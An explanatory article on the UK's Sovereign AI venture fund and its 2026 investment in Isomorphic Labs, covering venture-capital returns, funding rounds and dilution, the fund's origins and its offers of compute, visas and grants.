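# The UK Sovereign AI fund's investment in Isomorphic Labs

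## The investment and the terms needed to follow it

On 12 May 2026 the British government announced that Sovereign AI, its venture capital fund for AI companies, had bought shares in Isomorphic Labs, a London company that designs medicines with AI. The fund bought them in the company's Series B, a sale of new shares to a group of investors. The sale raised $2.1 billion, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026), but the government did not disclose how much of that was public money. *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* (UK government) gives £1–10 million as the fund's typical investment and describes the figures for particular deals as commercially sensitive.

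Sovereign AI opened in April 2026 with up to £500 million, and Isomorphic was the third company in which it took shares. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the fund at the time. Kanishka Narayan (2026), then a junior DSIT minister, explained in the written answer *Sovereign AI Fund* that the fund buys shares through British Technology Investments Ltd, a government-owned company. An independent committee makes the vast majority of investment decisions, but the company's board may decide exceptional cases. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments, as described in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

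Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, founded Isomorphic in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. The company now uses a larger set of unpublished models, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). Isomorphic developed within Alphabet, the American parent of Google and DeepMind, and Alphabet invested again in the Series B. According to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026), the round was only the second in which the company had taken outside capital.

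### How a venture fund makes money

A venture fund buys minority stakes in young private companies and holds them, often for many years, until it can sell. It can usually sell when a larger firm buys the company or when the company lists on a stock exchange. Until then the fund rarely receives any money, because young companies seldom pay dividends.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, found that about 55% of American startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the sum invested, but these produced about half of all gross returns. Their best-known case is Google, which other investors had turned down before Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in 1999. By the time Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, it was worth more than $4 billion.

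The CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, gives a simplified example of a portfolio in which an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times the money, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. The first ninety-five companies cost $95 million and return $95 million, so all of the profit comes from the remaining five.

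The evidence suggests that even good investors cannot spot those five in advance and skip the others. Kerr and his co-authors obtained one successful venture firm's internal records, including the scores its partners gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, which is close to no relationship. Venture investors therefore tend to spread money widely and insist that every company have at least a chance of becoming very large. James Wise, the chair of Sovereign AI, follows the same logic. He told one interviewer, as 150sec reported, that the fund would invest directly in 40 to 50 companies, and Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) quotes his condition that they "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success". Luck still matters a good deal with that many companies. If each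 investment had the one-in-a-hundred chance of a fifty-fold return that the stylised portfolio assumes, a fund with 45 holdings would have roughly a 36% chance of owning at least one such company.

Whole funds have less extreme results than single companies because they pool winners and losers. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, reported in *UK Venture Capital Financial Returns 2025* (2025) that British venture funds started between 2002 and 2020 were worth 1.84 times the money their investors had paid in. But the funds had returned only 0.69 times that money in cash, and the rest was the estimated value of shares they still held. Only 8% of the British funds had reached three times the money paid in, compared with 13% of American funds.

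A government that invests this way has to tolerate some failed investments, even though each would look bad on its own. HM Treasury accepts this in the *Financial Transaction Control Framework*, its rules for public loans and share purchases, which require officials to judge the rate of return across a portfolio. The portfolio should earn more than the government pays to borrow, unless the department openly accepted a loss from the outset to achieve a policy aim. The result of any one holding, including Isomorphic, therefore cannot show whether Sovereign AI has succeeded financially, although the gains on one very good holding could cover the losses on many bad ones.

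### Rounds, valuations and shrinking percentages

Companies raise venture money in stages, known as rounds, again because the failure rate is high. Kerr and his co-authors give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose a preliminary test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after subtracting the $110 cost. An investor should therefore be willing to pay up to $89 for the test, which buys a 10% chance of that $890. Splitting the money into stages makes the project worth trying because the investor can stop after a bad result.

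Funding rounds are named pre-seed, seed, then Series A, B, C and so on. The usual sizes below come from the Council for Science and Technology's *Innovation finance definitions*, a glossary for the government's scientific advisers, and the uses come mainly from the British Business Bank's *A guide to equity funding stages for your business*.

| Round | Usual size | What the money typically pays for |
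|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | about €475,000 | Market research and a first basic product |
| Seed | €1–4 million | Prototypes and the first important hires |
| Series A | €4–15 million | More staff, equipment and customers |
| Series B | €15–40 million | New products, new markets, infrastructure |
| Series C | €40–100 million | Rapid expansion, buying other companies |
| Series D and later | €40–100 million | Further growth, or a bridge to a sale or stock-market listing |

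Investors often call the later rounds the growth stage, though usage varies. The sums raised also vary by industry, and a company that develops drugs may spend heavily for years before it has anything to sell. Isomorphic's rounds were still far above the usual ranges. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) lists a first announced round of $600 million in March 2025, and the Series B of May 2026 was more than forty times the top of the usual range for a Series B. The term "Series B" indicates the round's place in the sequence but very little about the company's size or needs.

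In each round the company and its investors agree on a valuation. The pre-money valuation is what they take the company to be worth before the new money arrives. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. An investor's share of the company follows directly:

**ownership = cheque ÷ post-money valuation**

If a company has 8 million shares and investors agree to value them at £10 each, its pre-money valuation is £80 million. If it then sells 2 million new shares for £20 million, its post-money valuation is £100 million. A public fund that invests £5 million in this round gets 500,000 of the 10 million shares, or 5%.

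Some years later the company does well and raises another £100 million, this time at £40 a share. The pre-money valuation is now £400 million and the post-money valuation £500 million. The company issues 2.5 million new shares, bringing the total to 12.5 million. If the public fund does not buy any of them, it still has its 500,000 shares, but they are now 4% of the company. This is dilution, and the general rule is:

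**new ownership = old ownership × (pre-money valuation ÷ post-money valuation)**

Here that gives 5% × (400 ÷ 500) = 4%. The rule works because the old and new shares have the same price, so the ratio of the two valuations equals the ratio of the old number of shares to the new total. It leaves out, for example, extra shares for employees, which dilute everyone further.

The fund's stake can be diluted and still rise in value, although dilution is easily mistaken for a loss. Its 4% is worth £20 million, four times what it paid. Had the company done badly and raised £10 million at £4 a share, it would have been valued at £40 million before the round and £50 million after. The fund would again have ended up with 4%, but that stake would have been worth £2 million. The percentage falls by the same amount in both cases, and the difference in value comes entirely from the share price.

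An investor who wants to keep its percentage has to buy the same percentage of the new shares. In the successful case, that would cost the fund £5 million (5% of £100 million), as much as its original investment. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that Sovereign AI invested again when the company raised $5 billion in November 2026, so the shares bought in that round have to be added to the stake that remains under the dilution formula.

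The announcements of May 2026 give neither the size of the fund's investment nor Isomorphic's valuation, so the public stake can't be calculated from them. The company's post-money valuation must have been above $2.1 billion, because it includes the $2.1 billion just raised. A fifty-fold gain on shares bought in that round would therefore require a company worth more than $105 billion, even without later dilution. Such companies exist, but a fund that buys at this stage has given up much of the upside that makes seed investing worthwhile, presumably in exchange for a lower risk of losing everything.

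### Shares compared with grants, loans and contracts

A government with £5 million to spend on a company could instead make a grant, which the company ordinarily keeps. HM Treasury's letter to senior officials, *Government investment and strategic support* (2025), describes the reward for grants as indirect, in the form of growth, better jobs, further private investment and benefits that spill over to other firms. Loans and share purchases should also bring money back to the taxpayer.

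With a loan, the company must repay the £5 million with interest whether it thrives or only survives, and the lender gains nothing more if the company's value rises. A shareholder has no repayment date and no promised income. Shares are what the Treasury calls a residual claim, a claim on whatever is left after the company has paid its debts. That may be nothing, or it may be £20 million, as in the invented example.

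A procurement contract is different again, because the government pays for a product and expects to use it. Sovereign AI also offers to help companies with procurement, and *Investment beyond the cash* argues that an early government contract gives a startup revenue and credibility. But buying a company's shares gives the state no right to its products. The government would have to negotiate separately for the National Health Service to get a medicine from Isomorphic earlier or at a lower price.

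The public accounts also give ministers a reason to prefer shares to grants. Under the fiscal rules adopted in 2024, the value of an investment offsets the borrowing that pays for it, so the government's preferred measure of debt does not rise immediately, as the National Audit Office explains. A grant creates no asset to offset the borrowing. The advantage of shares lasts only as long as they hold their value, and a portfolio that earns less than the cost of borrowing makes the public finances worse over time.

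Under the *Companies Act 2006*, each share carries one vote unless the company's articles, its internal rules, provide otherwise. Shareholders pass ordinary resolutions by a simple majority and special resolutions by at least 75%. An investor with more than 25% of the votes can therefore block a special resolution alone, while an investor with 5% needs others to vote with it to block any resolution. The directors run the company and make most decisions about where to hire or build.

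Small investors can sometimes negotiate more influence. Venture investors often take a board seat, according to the British Business Bank, and a shareholders' agreement can give an investor a veto over particular decisions. The announcements of the Isomorphic investment mention neither a board seat nor a veto. The state has its own reason to avoid control, since a majority stake would move a company into the public sector for statistical purposes. HM Treasury warns that a smaller stake can do the same if it carries enough power. At least one older British state investor, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), normally takes minority stakes. NSSIF's *Investment Pathways* describes buying them on commercial terms alongside other investors.

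### What is in dispute

An obvious objection to the investment is that Isomorphic did not need the money. HM Treasury expects public investment to show additionality, meaning that it leads to activity that would not otherwise have happened, or would have happened later or on a smaller scale. An investment in Sovereign AI's usual range would have been less than 1% of the round, which also included money from Alphabet and from investment funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore. The Stack highlighted the oddity in its headline, *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab*. If the investment made a difference, it may have been through the support that came with the money, which included access to public supercomputers and help with visas, according to the notice from Sovereign AI (2026).

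Ministers have also given the fund a purpose that a private investor would not have. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that it would invest in strategically important AI companies and anchor them in Britain, which means keeping things like their headquarters, staff and intellectual property in the country. A small shareholder cannot secure this by voting, so whether the investment anchors Isomorphic in Britain depends on any conditions the fund obtained and on whether the fund's other help makes London a better place for the company to work.

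The fund also aims to earn a return for the taxpayer, which depends on the price it paid, later dilution and whether it eventually finds a buyer for its shares. This aim is in tension with the test of additionality. Shares in a company with strong prospects and wealthy backers are more likely to rise in value, but it is also harder to argue that such a company needed public money.

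## How Britain came to set up a state AI venture fund, up to March 2026

British governments have worried for years that the country is good at starting technology companies and poor at keeping them. Companies that begin with university research and raise their first money at home often turn to American investors or sell to a foreign buyer when they need much larger sums. In 2026, ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding* reported the government's view that too few firms were turning breakthrough research into large-scale commercial success, even though British AI startups had raised £6 billion in venture capital the year before. A House of Lords committee titled its report on the problem *Bleeding to death*. The report has chapters on pension funds, public procurement and visas, so the committee did not think a shortage of venture capital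 was the whole explanation.

### The sale of DeepMind

The usual example in AI is DeepMind. Demis Hassabis founded the laboratory in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in January 2014. Google did not publish the price, but the press reported that it was about £400 million. The government later set aside more than that for Sovereign AI, though a pound bought more in 2014.

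The laboratory stayed in London, where its researchers developed AlphaFold. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) lists Google DeepMind's headquarters among Britain's strengths in AI. Britain therefore kept many of the jobs, the taxes on the salaries and the experience that staff take to other employers. Google got the intellectual property, any future profits and the final say over budgets. Owning DeepMind also put Alphabet in a position to create Isomorphic, in which the British government would buy a small stake twelve years after Google's purchase.

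Britain might not have gained more if DeepMind had stayed independent. The laboratory spent heavily long before it earned much. According to its accounts, it lost about £477 million in 2019, which Google could afford. A £500 million fund could have covered about one such year, and £10 million, the top of Sovereign AI's usual range, would have bought 2.5% of DeepMind at the reported 2014 price. Keeping such a company independent takes several very large investors willing to wait for returns, and Britain has had few.

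### The arguments for and against public venture money

In 2017 a Treasury inquiry called the Patient Capital Review estimated that innovative British companies were short of about £4 billion of long-term finance a year. Companies seeking more than £5 million from investors had the most trouble. The British Business Bank's *Interim Evaluation of British Patient Capital* (2023) attributes the shortage to a self-reinforcing cycle. British venture funds have earned low returns, so pension funds and other large institutions put little money into them. The funds stay small and cannot keep supporting a company through its later funding rounds. They also tend to sell their shares earlier than American funds, which limits how far the companies can grow and keeps returns low.

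The gap is widest from about Series B onwards. *Written evidence from British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association*, which the trade body submitted to Parliament, cites a British Business Bank figure that American companies receive 1.4 times the late-stage funding of British ones. The association's members stand to gain from public investment in venture funds, but the fund managers and outside experts interviewed by the Bank's evaluators described the same shortage of late-stage funding.

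A shortage of finance does not by itself justify public money, because investors may have had good reasons to turn a company down. Economists usually add two arguments. The first is that founders know much more about their technology than investors do, so investors who cannot tell good companies from bad ones may refuse both. The second is that some of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it, for example when rivals learn from a new method or employees leave to start their own firms. Private investors have no reason to count these spillovers, but a government does, at least for those that stay in the country. The law firm Travers Smith, in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, also sees the influence on Labour policy of Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who argues that states have long paid for the riskiest stages of innovation and should share in the profits.

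The main argument against a public venture fund is that public money may crowd out private money. Suppose a company wants to raise £20 million and private investors have offered all of it. If a public fund takes £5 million of the round, the private investors put in £15 million and the company does what it would have done anyway. The fund may still make a profit, but its additionality is zero. If private investors would offer only £12 million, the public £5 million does increase the company's funding. Even then, the wider benefit depends on what the company does with the money and on whether the people it hires would otherwise have done equally useful work.

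Critics also doubt that governments choose well. Ministers may favour companies that promise jobs in politically useful places, and may find it hard to abandon a failing company they have praised in public. A fund with several aims can always claim success by citing whichever one it has met. The National Audit Office's *British Business Bank* (2020) reports that auditors and MPs had found that earlier British government interventions in business finance lacked coherence, transparency and clear criteria for success. Official enthusiasm may also achieve very little. The Cato Institute's *Government Incentives for Entrepreneurship* gives the example of Saudi Arabia, where companies raised only $50 million of venture capital in 2018. As a share of national income, that was one-sixtieth of the Israeli level.

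### What economists have found in other countries

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) tracked 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. About 9% had some money from a fund that a government owned or supported. By the end of 2009, 18.9% of these companies had listed on a stock exchange or been sold, compared with 15.3% of those with only private investors.

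The result depended on how much of the money was public. The economists compared companies from the same country and industry that had first raised money in the same year. Those that got less than a third of their venture capital from public sources did better than purely private ones. Those that got between one third and two thirds did about as well as the private ones, and those above two thirds did worse. The few with no private money did about as well as the purely private ones, which is harder to explain.

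The economists tested whether this pattern arose because public investors had picked better companies. They looked at how plentiful public venture money was in each country and year, which affects how much public money a company receives but should not depend on how good that company is. They found the same pattern when they used only the differences in funding that this supply could explain. They acknowledge that the method cannot rule out that governments deliberately become more active in certain markets.

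The advantage of minority public funding appeared only where governments supported private funds, for instance with tax credits or matching money. A minority stake had no significant effect where the government owned the fund. The British government owns Sovereign AI, which takes minority stakes alongside private investors, so it falls into the second group. Brander and his co-authors suspect that government-owned funds have several objectives, which may interfere with their partners' pursuit of profit.

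The study is also hard to apply to Isomorphic. The economists excluded companies that had received more than $1 billion of investment, because venture investments are normally much smaller, and Isomorphic raised more than twice that in its Series B alone. They also counted a sale to another company as a success unless they knew that the price was lower than the amount invested. Google's purchase of DeepMind would therefore count as a success, although people who complain that Britain loses its best companies regard it as a failure.

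The economists also found that companies with mostly public funding did worse only if they had first raised money when venture capital was abundant in their country. Companies with minority public funding did better whether venture capital was abundant or scarce. British AI companies had no general shortage of investors when the fund opened. They raised more than £3 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to DSIT figures in Computer Weekly (2026). Small stakes avoid the combination that did worst in the study, which was majority public funding when venture capital was abundant. But when private money is so plentiful, a public investor has more difficulty finding promising companies that would otherwise go unfunded.

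*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), the version published five years later, dealt more directly with crowding out. It found that companies with both public and private investors raised more in total than companies with private investors alone, and that markets with more public venture money had more venture-backed companies. Public money therefore seems mostly to have added to private money. Companies with both kinds of investor were also more likely to be listed or sold. The larger sums they raised accounted for most of that difference, which suggests that public investors helped mainly by providing money, and less through their advice or judgement.

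Research on single countries is less encouraging. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found signs that government-backed funds in Canada crowded out private ones and did less to help the companies they backed. *Gain or pain?*, a study of China, found that companies backed jointly by public and private funds were less likely to survive to another funding round than companies backed by several private funds. This may be because public and private investors found it hard to work together.

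### What British schemes achieved

Britain's own evidence comes mostly from programmes that the British Business Bank runs. The largest relevant one is British Patient Capital, which the government launched in 2018 with £2.5 billion in response to the Treasury's review. It puts most of its money into private venture funds, whose managers choose the companies, so its results do not carry over directly to a fund that picks companies itself.

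The consultancy SQW and its partners evaluated the programme for the Bank. They interviewed 22 fund managers, surveyed 48 companies and compared companies in the programme with similar ones that had raised venture capital elsewhere. They estimated that the funding had created between 4,600 and 5,000 additional jobs. They also calculated that every £1 of cost would produce £3.20 of additional economic output, although this depends on forecasts to 2031.

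The evaluators concluded that most companies would have raised some money without the programme, but more slowly or, less often, in smaller amounts. Two thirds of the companies surveyed expected their growth would have been slower, smaller or of lower quality without the programme, and a quarter said they would not have grown at all. These are the companies' own guesses, and companies have little reason to say they didn't need their investor. The programme had committed £977 million to funds that also raised £4.9 billion from private investors. That is about £5 of private money for every public pound, but nobody knows how much of the private money would have been invested anyway.

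An older programme, Enterprise Capital Funds, also invests through private managers but focuses on younger companies. The British Business Bank's *Enterprise Capital Funds are helping to close the ‘equity gap’* credits the 388 companies funded through the programme between 2011 and 2019 with almost 8,000 new jobs and £2.2 billion in additional sales.

Future Fund: Breakthrough, which opened in 2021, is the closest precedent for Sovereign AI. British Patient Capital uses it to invest directly in research-heavy companies, usually £5–10 million at a time and always alongside private investors. A company must be registered in Britain and do most of its research and development there. According to the British Business Bank, the programme had committed £134 million to 18 companies, which received £863 million from private investors at the same time, making the public share about 13%.

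The research firm Ipsos assessed this programme in 2024. The British Business Bank's *Future Fund* (2024) summarises its findings that the programme was on course to meet its financial targets and was increasing the size of funding rounds. Leasing Life also reported that the programme's inability to lead deals was a weakness. The lead investor in a round normally negotiates the price and main terms, and the others then decide whether to join. If a public fund can only join, it cannot help a good company that has no private investor willing to lead its round. The companies it can help have already convinced another investor, which limits how much its money can add to what they would have raised anyway.

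The original Future Fund had worse financial results. The government created it during the Covid-19 pandemic for companies struggling to raise money. The British Business Bank's *Future Fund evaluation report* (2022) explains that each company could borrow between £125,000 and £5 million if it raised at least as much from private investors, and that the loans could convert into shares. The scheme lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies.

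Of the recipients surveyed by evaluators, 70% said they would have closed within one to three years without the money, according to the British Business Bank's *Future Fund was critical for business survival finds independent assessment*, but many closed anyway. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Taxpayers Lose £400 Million on Covid Startup Rescue Fund* (2025) put the remaining portfolio at £609 million in March 2025. Together with the £128 million the government had already collected, this was about £400 million less than it had paid out. Private investors had put their own money into every one of these companies, but this did not protect the taxpayer.

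Still, the Future Fund is a poor guide to how Sovereign AI will perform. It was an emergency scheme for companies in difficulty. Quinn's *Covid Era Future Fund Claims Growth, But at Steep Cost to Taxpayers* cites a press report that the Bank's chief executive warned from the start that the scheme would attract only "second-tier" firms. In June 2025 the fund still held shares in 667 companies, a few of which might yet do very well. The evaluators considered it too early to judge the return.

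### From the Action Plan to the fund

Sovereign AI began as the last of fifty recommendations in the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Peter Kyle, the new science and technology secretary, asked Matt Clifford to write the plan soon after Labour won the 2024 election. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025 and agreed to take forward all fifty recommendations, although Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) noted slight reservations about two of them.

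Clifford wrote that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and that this required national champions, British companies at the forefront of AI. He did not expect private investors alone to pay for a new rival to the leading firms, especially in the next two or three years. His fiftieth recommendation was therefore to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI. His models for a more active state were Singapore's Economic Development Board and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which guided investment into chosen industries after the Second World War. Brander and colleagues list the Singapore board's investment arm, EDBI, as an example of a government-owned venture fund, a type whose minority stakes brought no measurable advantage.

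Clifford wanted the unit to do more than buy shares. It could also form joint ventures with companies, find them sites for data centres, give them access to public data and help them recruit abroad. In return, it should get Britain a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. Clifford wanted "concentrated bets" on the most important areas of research, and he thought AI for science was especially promising because Britain already had the talent and valuable public data. Isomorphic fits that description well, but Wise later said he wanted a portfolio of 40 to 50 companies, which is harder to reconcile with concentrated bets.

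In a statement to Parliament, Kyle promised that the new team would work with the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines under the venture capitalist Kate Bingham. The comparison was loose, because the taskforce had one urgent problem and could tell within months whether a vaccine worked, while a venture fund may wait a decade to learn whether its investments were good.

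The money came from the government's June 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years and provided up to £500 million. DSIT established the Sovereign AI Unit the same year. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) describes a broad mandate, from computing infrastructure and data to companies that apply AI, and mentions agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI among the unit's early activities.

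In its first year, before it became a venture investor, the unit gave public computing time to researchers, including the Cambridge team behind MACE, a model for simulating materials. It also expanded Encode, a fellowship run by ARIA and the investment firm Pillar VC, and gave £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium that produces data on molecular structures for AI drug discovery.

Meanwhile, the American government had made a much larger investment in a technology company. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of its shares. All of this money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, most of them under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States. Intel received no more than the government had already promised, so the main effect of the purchase was to give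 taxpayers shares in return. The government took no board seat.

The US investment in Intel differed from Britain's fund in several ways. Intel was a large listed company that had fallen behind its competitors, and it published the price and size of the stake. Sovereign AI buys new shares in private companies that it expects to grow quickly. The Intel stake also cost about thirteen times the British fund's entire budget. Clifford had recommended direct investment in companies seven months before the Intel deal, so Britain did not take the idea from Washington. But both governments had decided that a company that receives public money should give the state a share of any gains.

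In November 2025 the British government announced that James Wise, a partner at the London venture capital firm Balderton Capital, would chair the unit. He had spent twelve years investing in startups. Anglofuturism's *James Wise* described his task as moving government away from handing out grants and somewhat closer to working like an investor. He kept his position at Balderton, which later led to questions about conflicts of interest.

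By January 2026 ministers considered 38 of the fifty recommendations complete. They announced in a progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that the next phase of the unit would begin in April. The report still refers to Britain's stake in frontier AI, but describes the task as helping British companies to lead in "critical parts of the AI value chain", the series of businesses from chips and data to finished products. This is broader than Clifford's aim of national champions, and probably more realistic for £500 million, since a company can be important to that chain without building the most advanced models.

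In March 2026 the government confirmed that the unit would operate as a venture fund. BeBeez's *UK to launch £500m Sovereign AI venture fund* (2026) gave the opening date as 16 April. The £500m budget was large for a new public investor but small relative to the problem ministers wanted to solve. British AI startups had raised twelve times that amount from venture investors in 2025. If the fund had spent it all in one year, it would have covered an eighth of the annual shortage of long-term finance estimated in the Treasury's 2017 review.

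## What the fund was set up to do, April 2026

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, launched Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, a British self-driving technology company. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) said she expected Britain's security and prosperity to depend on AI, and argued that the country needed more control over it and should receive more of the benefits. In an announcement that evening, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the UK government also promised to reduce Britain's reliance on a few foreign technology companies for critical AI.

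Sovereign AI's *Our mission* says that founders should start in Britain, grow there and win globally, and that Britain should share in their success. The aims of keeping companies in Britain and sharing in their success can conflict. If the government had been an early shareholder in DeepMind, it would probably have made a good profit when Google bought the company, but the sale moved control of the laboratory abroad.

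In May, Narayan told Parliament that the government would judge the fund's value for money by whether it helped strategically important AI companies grow, anchored them in Britain, attracted private money and strengthened the wider industry. He gave no numerical targets and did not rank these aims, so it is hard to say what result would count as failure.

At the launch, James Wise, the fund's chair, set a stricter test for individual companies. He said the fund would back companies it considered national priorities, and on commercial terms. The fund should therefore turn down a company that matters to national security but will never earn much, as well as a very profitable one with no strategic importance.

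### Capital

The fund usually invests £1–10 million in a company. Tech.eu reported at the launch that most investments were between £5 million and £10 million, mainly in seed and Series A rounds. It also reported that the fund could lead rounds as well as join them. Future Fund: Breakthrough could only join them, so Sovereign AI is more likely to finance work that would not otherwise happen.

The fund invests on "market terms", meaning it buys shares at a price and on conditions that a private investor would accept.

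Wise also promised speed, because some venture investors had predicted that the fund would be slow and bureaucratic. He described a recent deal in which his team met the founders on a Monday, did due diligence (checks on the company and its prospects) on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday. Founders with several offers value a quick answer, but one day is very little time to examine a young company, let alone to establish whether it could have raised the money elsewhere.

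The day after the launch, the fund's website listed investments of £1–20 million, and later that month Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives, reported a £20 million cap. However, the government gave £1–10 million as the typical range on 27 April, and the fund's strategy statement in May gave "up to £10m". The Sovereign AI home page eventually displayed £1–10 million, although its hidden description for search engines still gave £1–20 million.

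Both ranges could be right if £10 million was the usual maximum and £20 million was the absolute maximum. The difference hardly matters for Isomorphic, because even £20 million was about 1.3% of the company's Series B. This calculation uses the exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound in *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, an American government briefing from the International Trade Administration.

It is also unclear how much of the £500 million the fund can spend on shares. The launch announcement mentioned a £282 million offer to support startups' research and development, but did not make clear whether this was part of the £500 million. If it was, about £218 million would be left for shares. That would be enough for 21 investments of £10 million, or an average of £4.8 million in each of 45 companies, the midpoint of the range Wise has given for the portfolio's size.

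### Computing time

Young AI companies often need a lot of computing power before they have anything to sell. Sovereign AI offers each startup up to 1 million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the network of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip most often used to train AI models. A million GPU hours is enough to run 1,000 of these chips continuously for about six weeks.

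Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* says the fund awarded a little over 3 million GPU hours in its first round and valued them at £14 million, or about £4.70 an hour. At that rate, a full allocation of 1 million hours would be worth about £4.7 million. Commercial prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, and a startup that could rent similar chips for £2 an hour would pay only £2 million. At either price, the computing time can be worth as much to a small company as an investment from the fund.

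Cosine, a London startup that makes AI coding tools, received 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). At the fund's implied price, these were worth about £2.3 million ($3.2 million), a large sum for a company that had raised only $8 million from investors since it was founded in 2022.

The ordinary routes to the public supercomputers offer much less computing time. Under the Rapid Access scheme, small and medium-sized organisations can get up to 20,000 GPU hours, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Sovereign AI's largest award is fifty times that. Applicants to the fund must do substantial AI research in Britain. The fund then assesses their strategic relevance, the technical quality of their work, their growth prospects and whether they need that much computing, according to Sovereign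 AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

Demand quickly exceeded what the network could supply. By June 2026 the fund had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The AIRR had just over 5,500 GPUs in August, which would provide about 48 million hours a year if they were never idle. The applicants had therefore asked for almost seventeen months of the entire network's time. The fund responded by doubling the computing time available to startups. They get this time free, but it leaves less for the academic researchers who share the network.

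### Visas

At launch, the fund also offered to help companies it invests in recruit from abroad. They can get visa decisions within one working day, and the fund pays for an initial ten visas for research and development staff. It also gives companies a contact who can try to resolve delays.

The fund later set out the details in a reimbursement scheme, which lets companies reclaim visa application fees, the charges for sponsoring a foreign worker, the surcharge migrants pay towards the health service and the fee for a faster decision. The scheme covers existing routes, such as the Skilled Worker and Global Talent visas, so recruits still have to qualify in the usual way. It is open to companies in which the fund owns shares, and to those that receive computing time, grants or contracts from the fund if they meet its strategic criteria.

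Ten paid visas could help a startup with twenty employees and little cash a good deal, but the fees are trivial for a company that has just raised $2.1 billion, which would probably benefit more from a fast decision or a helpful official.

Kendall also offered to have the fund pay the legal fees of startups registered abroad that worked with it and wanted to "flip" into British companies. In a flip, the owners usually exchange their shares in the existing parent company for shares in a new one registered in another country.

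### Datasets, laboratories and contracts

The fund uses the term "strategic assets" for research resources that several companies could use. It began with high-quality AI datasets and autonomous laboratories, where machines run experiments with little human help. A startup can build such a resource itself, form a consortium with universities or leave the work to another organisation. The fund prioritises projects that benefit startups across the industry.

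This part of the offer has a clearer economic justification than many of the share purchases. A shared dataset benefits others besides the company that builds it, so a company may never build one without a grant. OpenBind, the drug-discovery data project that the unit had already supported, is an example of the kind of resource it has in mind.

The first competition for these grants ran from the day of the launch until 5 June 2026. It had £9 million to award in grants of £1–9 million, enough for one to nine projects, according to GrantFinder's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Open to UK Organisations*. The government planned to follow it with a programme of up to £160 million later in the year, subject to approval.

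The fund also promised to help companies win government contracts, but this was the least developed part of the offer at launch. In August 2026 the fund was still asking companies to help it design the scheme. The scheme it later opened offers up to £100 million for new AI products from British startups and small and medium-sized companies, which keep the intellectual property. It began by inviting proposals on four problems, none of which involves drug discovery: productivity in the National Health Service, AI for the armed forces, more efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents.

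Finally, the fund offers help with regulation and access to public data. For a drug company, this could mean an introduction to the Health Data Research Service, a public body that handles access to health records for research. The fund has promised only to help companies identify such data and seek access to it, and it cannot guarantee access.

### The five priority sectors

At its launch the fund asked for applications in five areas, which Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders* describes:

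- **Compute and infrastructure:** new kinds of chip, and software that uses existing chips more efficiently.
- **New foundation models and AI research:** new designs and training methods, especially those that need less computing. Foundation models are large, general models that developers adapt to many tasks.
- **Health and life sciences:** the design of medicines, diagnostic systems and tools for the National Health Service.
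- **Scientific discovery:** AI for designing materials and proteins, simulation tools and automated laboratories.
- **Trust, safety and assurance:** ways to test, monitor and audit AI systems.

The fund later added a sixth area, physical and industrial AI.

Drug design falls under health and life sciences. The fund wanted companies that "use AI to design novel therapeutics", not only to search collections of existing compounds. Isomorphic fits this description almost exactly. Its work also overlaps with scientific discovery, which includes engineering proteins and molecules.

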